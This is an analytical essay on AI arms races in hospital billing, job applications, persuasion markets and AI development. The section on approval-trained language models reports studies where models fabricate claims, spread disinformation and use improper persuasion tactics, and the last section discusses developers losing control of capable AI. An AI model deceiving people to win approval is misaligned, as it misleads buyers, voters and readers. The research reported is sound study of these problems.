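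### Independent evidence on scribes

*Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes and Physician Financial Productivity* (Holmgren, Fenton and colleagues, 2026) compared 698 doctors who adopted AI scribes with 867 who didn't, over the same period in the University of California San Francisco's health system. Changes that affected both groups, such as new coding rules, should therefore largely cancel out.

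Doctors who adopted an AI scribe billed an extra 1.81 *relative value units* a week, the units Medicare uses to price doctors' services, worth about $3,044 a year per doctor. They also saw 0.80 more patients a week, so some of the money paid for additional care. Billing per visit rose by 0.04 units, or about $1.30 at Medicare's rate. Insurers did not deny a larger share of these doctors' claims. The doctors chose whether to use a scribe, which may have affected the results, and the researchers could not tell upcoding from accurate coding or additional services.

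Mass General Brigham's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest Reductions in EHR Documentation Time* reports a similarly small gain of $167 a month per adopting clinician, from seeing more patients. Vendors claim much larger gains. Wennberg and colleagues cite one vendor's figure of an extra $13,000 a year per clinician, more than four times the San Francisco estimate.

Some outpatient data do show large changes. Trilliant Health's *Increased Outpatient Coding Intensity Following Hospital Adoption of AI Enabled Scribing* found that the share of visits billed at high levels rose by about 12 to 20 percentage points for new patients and 7 to 12 for established ones. These are total changes over the study period, so they include the effects of anything besides the scribes that changed. The rise across six health systems may reflect more accurate records, according to Healthcare Innovation's *What’s the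 Link Between Ambient Scribes and Increased Coding Intensity?*, in which Trilliant's research chief, Allison Oakes, discussed the findings.

All three studies concern visits to doctors. None of them tests the software insurers mainly complain about, which searches hospital records for secondary diagnoses.

People in the industry seem less divided in private. The Peterson Health Technology Institute, a non-profit that evaluates health technology, held a closed workshop for hospitals, insurers, investors and officials in January 2026. Its director, Caroline Pearson, told the Advisory Board (2026) that participants from all sides accepted that scribes increase coding intensity. The institute's *Administrative AI* (2026) reaches the same conclusion. Besides participants' accounts, it cites the Blue Cross Blue Shield analysis and a report on the products of Suki, which sells scribes. In that report,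 one health system billed 5% more visits at level 5 and 7% more at level 4 after it adopted a scribe. Insurers produced the analysis and the report concerns a vendor's own product, so neither adds much independent confirmation.

### Money moved and value lost

The extra $942 million is mostly a transfer from employers and insured people to hospitals, which may spend it on care. Accurate coding has the same effect here as upcoding, because both raise the price of a stay without changing the treatment.

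The transfer still gives hospitals a reason to compete on coding. Suppose two hospitals each treat 100 patients, with 60 simple cases paid at $10,000 each and 40 complex cases paid at $20,000 each. Each hospital receives $1.4 million. One then buys coding software that correctly finds complications in 20 of the cases it would have billed as simple, which raises its revenue to $1.6 million. The insurer responds by cutting all its prices by the same percentage to bring total spending back to $2.8 million.

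| Situation | First hospital's revenue | Second hospital's revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Neither has the software | $1.40 million | $1.40 million |
| Only the first has it, before the price cut | $1.60 million | $1.40 million |
| Only the first has it, after the price cut | $1.49 million | $1.31 million |
| Both have it, after a further cut | $1.40 million | $1.40 million |

The second hospital loses money although it has changed nothing, so it has to buy the software too. In the end both hospitals have their original revenue and an extra bill for software. Real insurers have begun to make cuts of this kind, though they don't hold their spending exactly constant. According to the Advisory Board, when level 4 and 5 visits are unusually frequent, many insurers now pay for them at one level lower, an average difference of about $50. The Peterson institute warns that broad cuts may hurt hospitals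 without the software, which tend to be smaller, rural and independent.

A second loss comes from administration. Insurers require doctors to get advance approval for many treatments, called *prior authorization*. The Peterson institute cites estimates that each submission costs the insurer $40 to $50 and the provider $20 to $30. As with the builders, making each submission cheaper might not reduce total spending. If AI halved the cost of a submission but tripled the number, the total would rise by half. Several workshop participants described "bot wars", in which automated systems multiply the messages about a single request. The institute found no evidence yet that AI has lowered the average cost per claim once the price of the software is included. These reports are early and mostly anecdotal, and nobody has measured the total cost.

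Patients lose when the exchange delays or prevents useful treatment. Of every 100 denials in Medicare Advantage, patients or their doctors appeal about 12, and insurers reverse about 10 of those. Some of the 88 denials that nobody appeals are surely mistakes, but perhaps not most, because appealed cases are probably stronger than average. UnitedHealthcare's Medicare Advantage plans refused 22.7% of requests for care after hospital discharge in 2022, according to a US Senate investigation reported by Infobae. That rate alone doesn't show how many refusals were wrong or what part AI played.

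Reviewing claims also has benefits. The Peterson institute cites estimates that prior authorization cuts medical and drug spending by as much as 5%, and some of the treatment it prevents would have done little good. Only the cost and harm that a simpler form of review would avoid are waste.

### Will the effect level off?

Tim Noel, the head of UnitedHealthcare, acknowledged in June 2026 that hospitals' AI billing tools had raised costs, but said the effect would reach saturation and not persist. Noel gave no data for the remark, which Becker's *UnitedHealthcare CEO* reports. UnitedHealthcare's parent company has interests on both sides, because it also sells an AI coding tool that more than 100 hospital systems use.

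Software can probably raise hospital bills only so far, because a stay has only a few severity levels and the bill can't go up further once the software has found every defensible complication. The Blue Cross figures offer some support for this. Among the hospitals with the fastest growth, the share of complex stays rose by 5.8 percentage points in the year to early 2024 and by 3.7 points in the next year.

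But the other 90% of hospitals sped up, from a rise of 0.7 points one year to 1.3 the next. They would have to rise another 4.4 points to match the leaders, slightly more than their increase over the three years. So costs could keep growing for some time even if the leaders stopped rising. Two yearly changes are too few to establish a trend in either group.

Even if coding does reach a limit, the extra payments will stop growing but will continue. In the two-hospital example, the software adds $200,000 a year to each hospital's revenue for as long as prices stay the same. As one care provider at the Peterson workshop said, "Bots don't get tired of asking questions", and a limit on severity levels does not restrict the number of denials, appeals and requests for information.

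Kim (2026) points out in *AI was supposed to cut health care costs* that AI could eventually reduce costs by automating administration or catching diseases earlier. The consultancy PwC ranks AI billing as the leading new pressure on medical costs for 2027, although labour and supplies account for more of the increase.

### Ways to limit the contest

If hospitals and insurers used the same published criteria, they would have less to argue about. For anaemia, they could agree on the haemoglobin level and type of monitoring that justify the higher payment. Prior authorization is currently far from having shared criteria. Four large insurers together require it for more than 5,000 procedures, but only 3% of those procedures are on all four insurers' lists.

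Starting in January 2027, a federal rule will require many insurers to let doctors look up requirements and receive decisions electronically. The rule standardizes how insurers exchange information but lets each insurer decide what counts as necessary care, so it should help more with missing documents than with medical disagreements. In a pilot at the Cleveland Clinic, a system that automatically checked drug requests cut appeals by 88% and denials for missing information by 68%, according to the company that sells it.

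Participants in the Peterson workshop generally supported changing what insurers pay. Lower prices for the affected levels could bring spending back down, but the two-hospital example shows that they wouldn't end the race, since each hospital would still gain by recording more than its rival. A single price for all bowel operations would remove that reward, but it would underpay hospitals with sicker patients and give them a reason to turn those patients away. Paying extra only when doctors give a transfusion would encourage unnecessary transfusions. A payment system that adjusts for illness therefore needs evidence of illness that hospitals can't easily inflate.

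State legislators have concentrated on insurers. In 2026, members of the Missouri and Indiana legislatures introduced legislation to restrict insurers' use of AI to lower the level of a bill. Such limits could protect hospitals from automatic cuts that nobody has checked against a medical record, but alone they would leave hospitals free to keep raising the codes. The Peterson institute's proposals for audits and for disclosure of AI use in coding would restrain hospitals. KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* warns that the Trump administration's plan to pre-empt many state AI laws could nullify those laws' protections for patients.

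## Job applicants whose AI-written letters stop telling employers anything

Writing a cover letter for a particular job used to take time, and applicants who were poorly suited or not very interested had less reason to spend it. Employers could therefore learn about an applicant's fit and interest from a letter, even if the job involved no writing. With AI, applicants can now produce such letters in almost no time. As with the hospitals and insurers, each system does what its user wants, but when every applicant sends a good letter, employers find it harder to tell whom to hire.

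Economists call a costly action that reveals a hidden quality a *signal*. Michael Spence set out the theory in 1973. A signal works only if the action costs more for people who lack the quality than for people who have it. Suppose an employer wants one programmer and has ten applicants, two strong and eight weak. A strong programmer's work is worth $1,000 to the employer and a weak one's $400. The job is worth $200 to whoever gets it, after subtracting the effort of doing it. A strong applicant quickly sees what the job involves and can write a tailored letter in $40 worth of time. A weak one has to study the job first, so the letter takes $120 worth of time.

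If only the strong applicants write letters, each has an even chance of getting the job. That chance is worth $100, which leaves each of them $60 ahead after the cost of the letter. A weak applicant who also wrote one would have a one-in-three chance, worth about $67, which is less than the letter would cost them. So the weak applicants don't write letters, and the employer hires a strong programmer. When AI cuts the cost of a letter to $1 for everybody, all ten applicants send one, and the employer has to pick at random.

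| | Before AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Tailored letters sent | 2 | 10 |
| Total cost of letters | $80 | $10 |
| Expected gain of a strong applicant | $60 | $19 |
| Expected gain of a weak applicant | $0 | $19 |
| Average value of the work to the employer | $1,000 | $520 |

The applicants together save $70 on letters, but the employer gets work worth $480 less.

*The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling* (Vaccari, 2026) uses a model to show that AI can also cause waste while letters still reveal who is strong. Suppose being recognised as strong is worth $100 to any applicant, and each improvement to a letter costs a weak applicant $10 and a strong one $5. A strong applicant has to make ten improvements, at a cost of $50, before weak applicants gain nothing by imitating them. If AI lowers the two costs to $4 and $3, the strong applicant has to make 25 improvements and spends $75. Spending rises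 by half because AI has narrowed the gap between the two costs, whereas in the builders' contest cheaper effort left total spending unchanged.

### Evidence from an online job market

The most detailed evidence comes from Freelancer.com, a website where employers post short jobs and workers around the world apply with a price and a brief written proposal. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied about 61,000 coding jobs with budgets of $30 to $250, posted between January 2021 and July 2024, and the 2.7 million applications for them. They compared the periods before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. In April 2023 the site gave some paying members a button that writes a proposal for them. The researchers, unlike employers, could see who had used it.

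To measure tailoring, Galdin and Silbert had a language model answer nine questions about each proposal. Five asked whether it was specific to the job, such as whether the worker had understood the task, and these counted double. The other four covered general quality, such as clear English and relevant experience. A proposal that was nearly identical to another by the same worker got no points for being specific. Scores ran from 0 to 18. The researchers also measured effort as the time between a worker's first click on the job post and the application.

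Before ChatGPT, a proposal that scored one standard deviation higher (about three points) raised a worker's chances of getting the job as much as cutting the price by $26. A given worker scored higher on proposals they spent longer on. Among workers who got the job, those with higher scores were more likely to finish it with a five-star rating.

By the last four months of the data, the average tailoring score had risen from 5.2 to 7.5, and proposals written with the site's tool averaged 11.9. A standard deviation now covered more points, but employers valued it only as much as a $15 price cut. They still gave tailoring some weight, although it no longer predicted five-star work. Time spent on the application still predicted good work, but employers can't see that time, and among proposals written with the tool, those that took longer scored lower.

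Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, found a similar drop on the same site using a simpler measure of tailoring, the keyword overlap between proposal and job post. They used 5.8 million applications from January to September 2023. After the tool appeared, the link between tailoring and a callback, meaning a private chat with the employer, weakened by 52%. It weakened by 70% for proposals written with the tool and by 36% for the rest. Workers may have written some of the rest with ChatGPT, but the 36% drop suggests that those who wrote their own proposals also lost much of the benefit of tailoring.

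### Who gets hired without the signal

These observations don't show whether employers now hire less able people, because nobody observes ability directly. Galdin and Silbert therefore built a model of the site. Each worker knows their own ability and what doing the job would cost them, then chooses what price to bid and how much effort to put into the proposal. More able workers find this effort easier. The employer sees the prices, the proposals and the workers' records, estimates each worker's ability, and hires either the worker who offers the best value or nobody.

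The researchers fitted this model to data from before ChatGPT, inferring each worker's costs and ability from their price and effort. They then simulated the same market without informative proposals, so workers could compete only on price and employers had to judge ability from things like reputation and country.

In the simulation, employers hire workers from the top fifth of ability 19% less often and workers from the bottom fifth 14% more often. More able workers tend to have higher costs, so they can't match the lowest prices. Average wages fall by 5% and workers' total gains by 4%. Employers gain slightly because lower wages more than make up for hiring less able workers. Despite the large change in who gets hired, the combined gains of workers and employers fall by only 1%.

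The result depends on the assumption that effort on a proposal reveals ability, because the researchers have no separate measure of ability. The simulation also removes the signal completely, although employers in the real data still gave it some weight, and it doesn't let employers introduce new tests. Both choices probably overstate the loss. But the simulation also keeps the number of applications at its old level, which leaves out the work of sorting through more of them.

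Cui and colleagues found no change in wages, or in the share of jobs that led to an interview, a hire or a completed project, over the five months after the tool's release. That is some evidence against the simulated fall in wages, at least in the short run. It doesn't show who got the jobs, since employers could fill the same number with less able workers. Employers also turned to other information, and the link between callbacks and workers' reputation scores grew 22% stronger.

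### More applications and more screening

In Galdin and Silbert's data, the average job attracted 29 applications before ChatGPT and 63 afterwards. They estimate that employers considered about 12 of them before and 17 after, so many more went unread.

The average time per application fell from 1.47 minutes to 1.08. If these averages hold for all applications, workers together spent about 43 minutes applying for each job before ChatGPT and 68 minutes afterwards. This estimate is rough because the researchers could not time every application and took the later average from only the last few months. But it suggests AI saved time on each application without saving applicants time overall.

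Figures for the wider job market come mostly from companies with a commercial interest in hiring. Greenhouse, which sells recruiting software, counted an average of 116 applications per opening in 2022 and 244 in 2025, according to Black Enterprise's *Your AI-Generated Resume Could Be Hurting Your Job Search* (2026). Greenhouse also says the average candidate sends 239% more applications than when ChatGPT came out, according to *Job applicants are winning the AI arms race against recruiters*, an Economist article in Hindustan Times. In *LinkedIn CEO says that job seekers are sending out 30% more applications* (Burleigh, 2026), LinkedIn's chief executive puts the rise at only 30% since before the pandemic. These figures cover different people and periods, and a weak job market would raise them even without AI.

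Employers are automating too. Two thirds of recruiters told LinkedIn that they plan to use AI more for screening calls. Fully automatic rejection may be rarer than applicants fear, since 23 of 25 American recruiters in a study cited by Black Enterprise said their systems don't reject résumés for their content or format. But many systems rank applicants, and a low rank among 244 may have the same effect as rejection. Despite automation on both sides, the time needed to fill a vacancy has fallen only slightly since 2021, according to the recruiting-software company Ashby.

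*Applicants 'ghosted' as AI floods job market* (Edmunds, 2026) reports a New Zealand survey by the company Employment Hero in which 44% of the workforce said an employer had stopped responding to them during a job search. The company partly blames large numbers of unsuitable AI-written applications, but the survey can't show how much AI contributed.

### What could replace the letter

An employer could ask for evidence that AI can't easily produce, such as a supervised work trial. In the example with ten applicants, suppose a reliable test costs $30 per person. If the employer tests applicants one at a time and stops at the first strong one, it needs between three and four tests on average, which cost about $110 in total. That is much less than the $480 it would otherwise lose.

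But when applying is easy, 90 more weak applicants may also apply. Finding one of the two strong programmers among 100 people takes about 34 tests, which cost about $1,010. A strong programmer is worth only $588 more than a random choice from this larger pool, so the employer is better off not testing. Tests work best if something else keeps the number of applicants down.

A limit on applications can make applying a sign of interest again, though not of ability, because applying for one job uses up a chance to apply for another. OpenAI, for example, lets each person apply for at most five jobs in six months. Fees work similarly, since someone who expects to fail the test has little reason to pay even a small one, but they also keep out strong applicants who are short of money. Freelancer.com combines the two by allowing free members six applications a month and selling larger allowances,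 up to 100 for $8.95 a month when Cui and colleagues did their study. They suggest that these limits may explain why applications didn't surge when the tool arrived. The limits did not prevent the longer rise in Galdin and Silbert's data.

Other substitutes have their own drawbacks. Relying on past reviews makes it harder for newcomers to get a first job, and relying on referrals favours people with the right acquaintances. Firms that sell tests, such as Arctic Shores, recommend visual puzzles that applicants can't paste into a chatbot, but a puzzle helps only if it predicts how well people do the job. In one case in Vaccari's model, requiring employers to test more leaves them knowing less, because the AI company responds by serving weaker applicants instead of stronger ones.

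### When the gain exceeds the loss

The old letters also took effort to write, and they were sometimes unfair. A capable programmer who writes poor English could lose a job to a worse programmer who writes well. AI helps such people most. Cui and colleagues found that the workers who had tailored their proposals least before the tool arrived improved most once they had it. They also cite research by Wiles, Munyikwa and Horton in which older writing software that mainly corrected spelling and grammar helped workers get hired without making employers less satisfied.

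Employers may lose little information when AI corrects an applicant's English. In Galdin and Silbert's data from before ChatGPT, employers valued a one-standard-deviation increase in tailoring as much as a price cut of about $27. They valued the same increase in general quality, which included clear English, at less than $7. The more useful information was whether the worker had engaged with the job, and automatic tailoring hides it. If an applicant writes a rough but specific proposal and has AI correct the language, employers still get most of that information.

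*Labor market signals* (2026) also finds that AI improved weaker applicants' letters most, but this did not bring more interview invitations, because the improvement was concentrated in standard passages that recruiters care less about. *Does AI Cheapen Talk?* (Cowgill, Hernandez-Lagos and Wright, 2026) uses a model to show that applicants' access to AI can lead employers to make either more mistakes or fewer.

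In the ten-applicant example, whether AI leaves the group better off overall depends on how much more a strong programmer's work is worth than a weak one's. AI saves $70 on letters, but an employer choosing at random picks a weak programmer eight times in ten. If the difference in value is less than $87.50, the saving exceeds the average loss. This may well be true for a simple task that most applicants can do. The difference is usually larger for skilled work, so losing the signal matters more unless employers can check ability cheaply in another way.

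AI could also make applications more informative where jobs are easier to find. Galdin and Silbert point out that workers in those markets could use AI to explain what kind of work they want, instead of trying to look like the best candidate for every job.

### Why applicants keep using AI

Once the other nine applicants use AI, a strong applicant who writes a letter by hand spends $40 on a one-in-ten chance of getting the job, and that chance is worth only $20. Sending no tailored letter saves the $40 but probably rules the applicant out. Using AI gives the same one-in-ten chance for $1, which leaves the applicant $19 ahead, so the applicant would be worse off giving it up alone.

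If all ten applicants gave up AI-written letters together, the two strong ones would gain $41 each, but the eight weak ones would lose $19 each and would have reason to object. Losing the signal is therefore wasteful, but it isn't a negative-sum dynamic in the strict sense, because some participants benefit. The employer bears most of the loss in this example because pay is fixed, whereas workers bear most of it in Galdin and Silbert's simulation, where wages can fall.

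In 2022, workers on Freelancer.com didn't depend on AI writing tools for their livelihoods. They wrote their own proposals in a minute or two, and employers filled jobs at about the same rate as they did after the tools arrived. But the average application is now less than half as likely to win the job, so a typical worker would have to send more than twice as many to win as much work as before, which is hard to do without AI.

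An applicant who writes without AI might still benefit if employers knew they had. In *Labor market signals*, recruiters who learned that applicants were using AI placed more value on good letters written by people. Anthropic and Mastercard ask candidates not to send letters written entirely by AI, but an applicant who complies has no easy way to prove it. Software for detecting AI-written text is too unreliable to catch applicants who ignore the request.

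## Language models trained to win customers, votes and attention

Job applicants use AI to write what they think employers want to read. A company can go further by training a language model on its audience's reactions, so that the model learns to write whatever the audience prefers. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) did this in simulated markets for products, votes and attention. Training made the messages more popular, but in most cases it also made them more often false or inflammatory. The title alludes to Scott Alexander's *Meditations on Moloch*, and competitors in these markets sacrifice honesty.

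The experiments test *optimisation pressure* on a small scale. This is how strongly search, training or selection pushes behaviour towards whatever wins. Here the pressure comes from training, though selection can also act on whole firms and populations.

### Three simulated markets

In the sales market, a model reads the Amazon description of an electronic product and writes a one-paragraph pitch. In the election, it reads a candidate's biography and writes a short campaign speech. On social media, it reads a news article and writes a post meant to get as many likes as possible. El and Zou instructed the model in all three markets to stay faithful to its source. They used 1,024 items per market for training and another 1,024 for testing.

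The language model GPT-4o mini plays the audience of 20 characters, who each read two messages, comment on them and pick one. El and Zou trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, in two ways. In the simpler method, *rejection fine-tuning*, a model writes two messages about the same item, the audience votes, and training makes the model more likely to write messages like the winner. The second method, *text feedback*, also trains the model to predict the characters' comments, which explain what they liked and disliked. Each trained model then competes against its untrained version on new items.

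A larger model, GPT-4o, checked every message for misconduct. A post or speech counted as disinformation if it contained any number that was not in the source. For example, one post gave the death toll of a bombing as 80 when the figure in the article was at least 78. This measure also counts true figures from other sources as disinformation and misses false claims that contain no numbers. For sales, GPT-4o looked for conduct that would probably be unfair or deceptive under American consumer law, such as making up a silicone case in a pitch. It also looked for populist phrases in speeches and for posts that encourage dangerous or illegal acts. Human checkers agreed with 88 of 100 GPT-4o judgements.

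### What the training changed

El and Zou report that sales rose by 6.3% while deceptive marketing rose by 14.0%. Vote share rose by 4.9%, disinformation by 22.3% and populist rhetoric by 12.5%. On social media, engagement rose by 7.5%, disinformation by 188.6% and the promotion of harmful behaviour by 16.3%.

The gains are percentage points above an even split, so a 6.3% rise in sales means the trained model won 56.3% of its contests against the untrained one. The increases in misconduct are relative to starting rates that were mostly low. The sales pair of figures also combines results from two training methods, and the election pair combines results from two models. The table shows each increase in misconduct with the win rate of the same model trained the same way.

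| Misconduct | Model and method | Win rate | Before training | After training | Extra cases per 1,000 messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive pitches | Llama, text feedback | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% | 3 |
| Election disinformation | Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | 52.4% | 5.7% | 7.0% | 13 |
| Populist speeches | Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | 52.4% | 26.7% | 30.0% | 33 |
| Social media disinformation | Qwen, text feedback | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% | 31 |
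| Harmful encouragement | Qwen, text feedback | 57.5% | 1.6% | 1.9% | 3 |

The 14% rise in deceptive marketing therefore amounts to about three more pitches in every 1,000, and even that is uncertain. GPT-4o judged the pitches from before and after training three times each. In both sets, two of the three checks gave the same rate, 2.54%, so the whole increase comes from the remaining check in each set.

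The rise in Qwen's social media disinformation is much clearer, because all three checks gave nearly the same result. But Llama's disinformation in the same market fell from 7.8% to 5.5% as its posts became more popular. After training, Llama still invented more numbers than Qwen did, so in this market the choice of model mattered more than the training.

El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. Training again made every model more popular, but misconduct rose in 13 of 20 comparisons, compared with 18 for the first audience. Deceptive pitches and populist speeches increased with both audiences. With the second, election disinformation stayed level on average and harmful encouragement fell slightly. Models can evidently become more persuasive without becoming less honest, but training on approval alone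 does not favour honesty.

### How approval rewards false claims

Suppose 2% of a model's pitches contain an invented feature, and such a pitch beats an honest one six times in ten. If the model writes two pitches for each product and keeps the winner, about 2.4% of the winners will contain an invented feature. If the model then learns to write like the winners, its new pitches will contain invented features at that same rate. After ten such rounds the rate would be about 11%, even though nobody asked for false claims or rewarded them for being false. But if shoppers could check the claims, so that pitches with invented features beat honest ones only four times in ten, the first round would lower the rate to 1.6%.

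El and Zou show that popularity and misconduct usually rose together, but not that the false messages were the ones that won. Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) come closer to testing whether false messages win in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*. They trained models to act as prosecutors in cases from the Old Bailey, London's historic criminal court. The prosecutor argues from a fixed list of evidence over three rounds. After each round, another model, acting as a juror, reports how likely a conviction is. The prosecutor's reward depends almost entirely on how far the juror's estimate moves.

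The smaller of the two main models moved a sceptical juror, who started at 10%, up by 49 percentage points before training and by 86 afterwards. After training, it also made more than six fabricated claims per case, up from about one. The trained model used false information more often against a sceptical juror (in nearly all cases) than against a neutral one (in 73%).

Wei and colleagues also compared 8,800 arguments, adjusting for the strength of each case and for the model and prompt. The tactics most strongly linked to success included misrepresentation, false information and pressure on the juror to change belief, but also some honest ones, such as logical argument. These correlations don't prove that the false claims persuaded jurors, but they suggest that the reward failed to separate honest from dishonest persuasion.

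Some of the fabrications were probably not deliberate, because the models became worse during training at recognising when their own claims were unsupported by the evidence. Training them to detect fabrications did not reliably make them more honest. The best balance between honesty and persuasion came from combining guidance on acceptable tactics, a few honest examples and a penalty for misconduct.

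### What rivalry adds

The prosecutor in these cases had no rival, so training on approval is enough to produce false claims. El and Zou didn't really test rivalry either, because both messages in training came from the same model and no competitor adapted to what it wrote. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) found a similar effect in bargaining. Training raised both the models' payoffs and their dishonesty, without any special reward for deceiving.

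Rivalry does more to explain why firms would train models this way and find it hard to stop. Suppose two sellers, both using Llama, compete for 1,000 shoppers. If only one trains its model with text feedback, El and Zou's figures imply that it wins 559 customers and its rival 441. If both do, they presumably return to 500 each, but about 26 pitches in 1,000 are deceptive instead of 23. As with the builders' AI systems, either seller would lose customers by giving up the training alone, but both could drop it together without losing any.

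Competitive pressure can also affect models without further training. In *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had AI merchants write product listings from incomplete lists of features. When the prompts pressured them to win, the merchants made up features in 63% to 80% of listings, despite instructions to be honest. These rates aren't directly comparable to El and Zou's much lower ones because the two studies used different tasks and measures.

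Dishonesty doesn't always help a model win. In *Evolving Deception* (2026), AI bidders with explicit permission to deceive did so more but won no more often. Some of the strongest won 80% of the time when the prompt didn't mention deception and 66% when the prompt allowed it.

### Simulated listeners and small models

The characters in El and Zou's first audience include Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz* and a washed-up actor from the film *Galaxy Quest*, so their tastes are weak evidence of what real shoppers want. El and Zou therefore asked people to choose between pitches that Llama wrote for 49 products before and after training with text feedback. People picked the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 choices, or 56.2%, close to the 55.9% in the simulation.

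This is good evidence that the added persuasiveness carries over to people, though only 38 people made all those choices. But it is weak evidence on whether people fall for false claims. At a rate of 2.6%, only about one of the 49 trained pitches would have been deceptive, so deception can't explain most of people's preference for them.

*Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) offers better evidence that falsehoods make models more persuasive. When researchers instructed a model to use only accurate information, its ability to increase belief in conspiracy theories fell by about two thirds, while its ability to reduce such belief stayed about the same. The model could still mislead people with true statements. The experiment did not test training on approval, and such training might make the instruction less effective.

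El and Zou's models are also far smaller than the leading systems. Wei and colleagues cite a test in which Claude Opus 5, a much more capable model, used improper tactics to get better prices from suppliers. In *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026), twelve models traded with one another in a simulated market, and their capability did not predict which ones made false claims. Greater capability may therefore not solve the problem, but neither result shows how training on approval would affect a large model.

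### When competition protects the user

A user who can choose among several biased AI systems may do nearly as well as with one that fully shares the user's aims. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, prove this under a condition on how the providers' biases differ. In one of their examples, a doctor consults AI models from competing drug companies. Each model favours treatments that help the patient, but also its own company's drugs. These biases cancel out because a sale for one company is a lost sale for another, so the average of the models' aims matches the doctor's.

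Let u(a, y) be the value to the user of action a when y is the true state of the world, and let Uᵢ(a, y) be its value to provider i. The condition is that there are weights wᵢ, none of them negative and together equal to 1, and a constant c such that

|w₁U₁(a, y) + … + wₖUₖ(a, y) + c − u(a, y)| ≤ ε

for every action and every state. In words, some weighted average of the providers' aims must match the user's to within ε. The user doesn't have to know the weights.

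The providers choose how their models will answer, and the user then makes the best use of them. In every Nash equilibrium among the providers, the user's expected utility is at least what a perfectly aligned model would provide, minus 2ε. One version of this result assumes that a perfectly aligned model could teach the user the best action. Another instead assumes that the user evaluates all the models and then relies on the best one.

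To see why it works, suppose first that ε is zero and the user is doing worse than with a perfectly aligned model. If any provider switched to that model's answers, the user would gain. The weighted average of the providers' payoffs would rise by the same amount, so at least one provider would gain too. That provider would want to switch, so the original situation was not an equilibrium. When ε is above zero, the average can be off by up to ε both before and after the switch, so a loss of up to 2ε can persist. The argument holds only if the outcome is the same whichever provider switches, as it will be if the user acts on what the answer reveals, regardless of who gave it.

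The providers also have to take account of one another. In a courtroom example from Collina and colleagues, a judge knows that two thirds of defendants are guilty and hears from a prosecutor and a defence attorney, who both know the truth. If each ignores the other, the prosecutor reveals nothing, because the judge convicts by default. The defence attorney describes every innocent defendant as innocent, and half of the guilty ones too. The judge acquits everyone described as innocent and is right two times in three, no more often than if she had convicted everyone. But if the prosecutor considers the defence attorney's strategy, the prosecutor gains by telling the truth, because the judge then convicts the guilty defendants she would have acquitted.

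To test the condition, Collina and colleagues had a language model rate 1,000 moral scenarios, then rephrased its instructions in 100 ways to create 100 slightly different raters. The best weighted average of these raters had about half the squared error of the best single one. With movie ratings, where the target was real people's average scores, the error fell by more than 70%. A simple average did worse than the best single rater on the movies, so the weights matter. Mixtures of nine language models' answers also came closer to individual people's survey answers than any single model's did.

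In a separate test, they calculated the equilibria of small games with up to six providers. The user always did at least as well as the theorem predicts, and in most cases did clearly better with two providers than with one. These experiments support the mathematics and show that the condition can hold at least approximately, but none of them involved a provider trying to sell something to a real person.

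### What the audience can check

The user in Collina and colleagues' model knows how each AI responds in different situations and draws the right conclusions from its answers. If a seller's AI described every phone case as silicone, this user would know to ignore the word. El and Zou's shoppers see only two short pitches. They know nothing about either seller's record and never receive the product, so they can't catch a false claim or punish it later.

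The providers' aims differ as well. Suppose two sellers care only about making the sale, so each gets 1 if the shopper buys from it and 0 otherwise. Their average payoff is one half whichever product the shopper buys, so it can't match the shopper's interests, which depend on which product is better. The drug companies' models meet the condition only because their objectives also include the patient's welfare. Competition for customers is therefore not enough unless refunds, repeat business, penalties or something similar give sellers a reason to care whether buyers end up satisfied.

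Yang and colleagues designed a penalty for online marketplaces that can't verify sellers' claims. When buyers complain, it lowers the seller's rating, which reduces the seller's sales. To protect honest sellers from mistaken complaints, it ignores complaint rates below about 7.5%. Above that level, it is harsher on highly rated sellers because buyers are less likely to question their claims. In simulations, AI merchants made up far fewer features once doing so reduced their sales. But stating the rule in the prompt was not enough to make them correct themselves. They also needed a reminder, after their rating fell, to consider what might have caused it.

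Being able to check claims doesn't help if nobody checks them. In *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce*, false claims persisted even though the trading agents could have verified them.

### Who gained and who paid

In El and Zou's markets, sellers, candidates and influencers gained from training their models this way, as long as their rivals didn't do the same. The false claims harmed buyers, voters and readers, and would also harm any competitor that lost business by staying honest. El and Zou point out that companies pay for such harm only when the law holds them liable.

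It is less clear here than in the earlier cases that the AI did what its user wanted. The instructions asked for messages that were persuasive and faithful to the facts, but the training rewarded only popularity. A seller who cared only about sales got a better model, but a seller who also wanted truthful pitches got one that may deceive slightly more often. That seller would have trouble noticing three extra deceptive pitches in 1,000.

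Model providers could refuse to train models for such purposes. When El and Zou tried to train GPT-4o mini, OpenAI's service rejected the election task but accepted the sales and social media tasks. Such a refusal applies to all of a provider's customers at once, so it puts none of them at a disadvantage to the others. But it can't stop anyone from training an open model such as Qwen or Llama, which took El and Zou one or two hours per run on a single graphics processor.

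## AI developers trading safety for speed

Sellers who train a language model on their customers' approval may end up with a less honest model than they wanted. Companies and governments that build the most capable AI systems face a similar problem on a larger scale. Testing a system and learning to control it take time, which a rival can use to get ahead. In most of the earlier cases, each AI did what its user wanted, and the losses came from competition between users. Here, competition may leave developers too little time to make sure their systems do what the developers want. If a developer lost control of a very capable system, its rivals and everyone else could suffer too.

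The waste in such a race is the extra risk of disaster that developers accept only because others are racing. Nobody has measured this risk directly, so most of the evidence comes from mathematical models. Their results depend on their assumptions and conflict on some points that matter for policy.

### How much safety a lead can buy

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes a race to build the first AI powerful enough to transform the world. Each team has a capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

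A team values its own success at 1, another team's success at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0. Here e is *enmity*, or how much a team minds losing. At an enmity of 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and at 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

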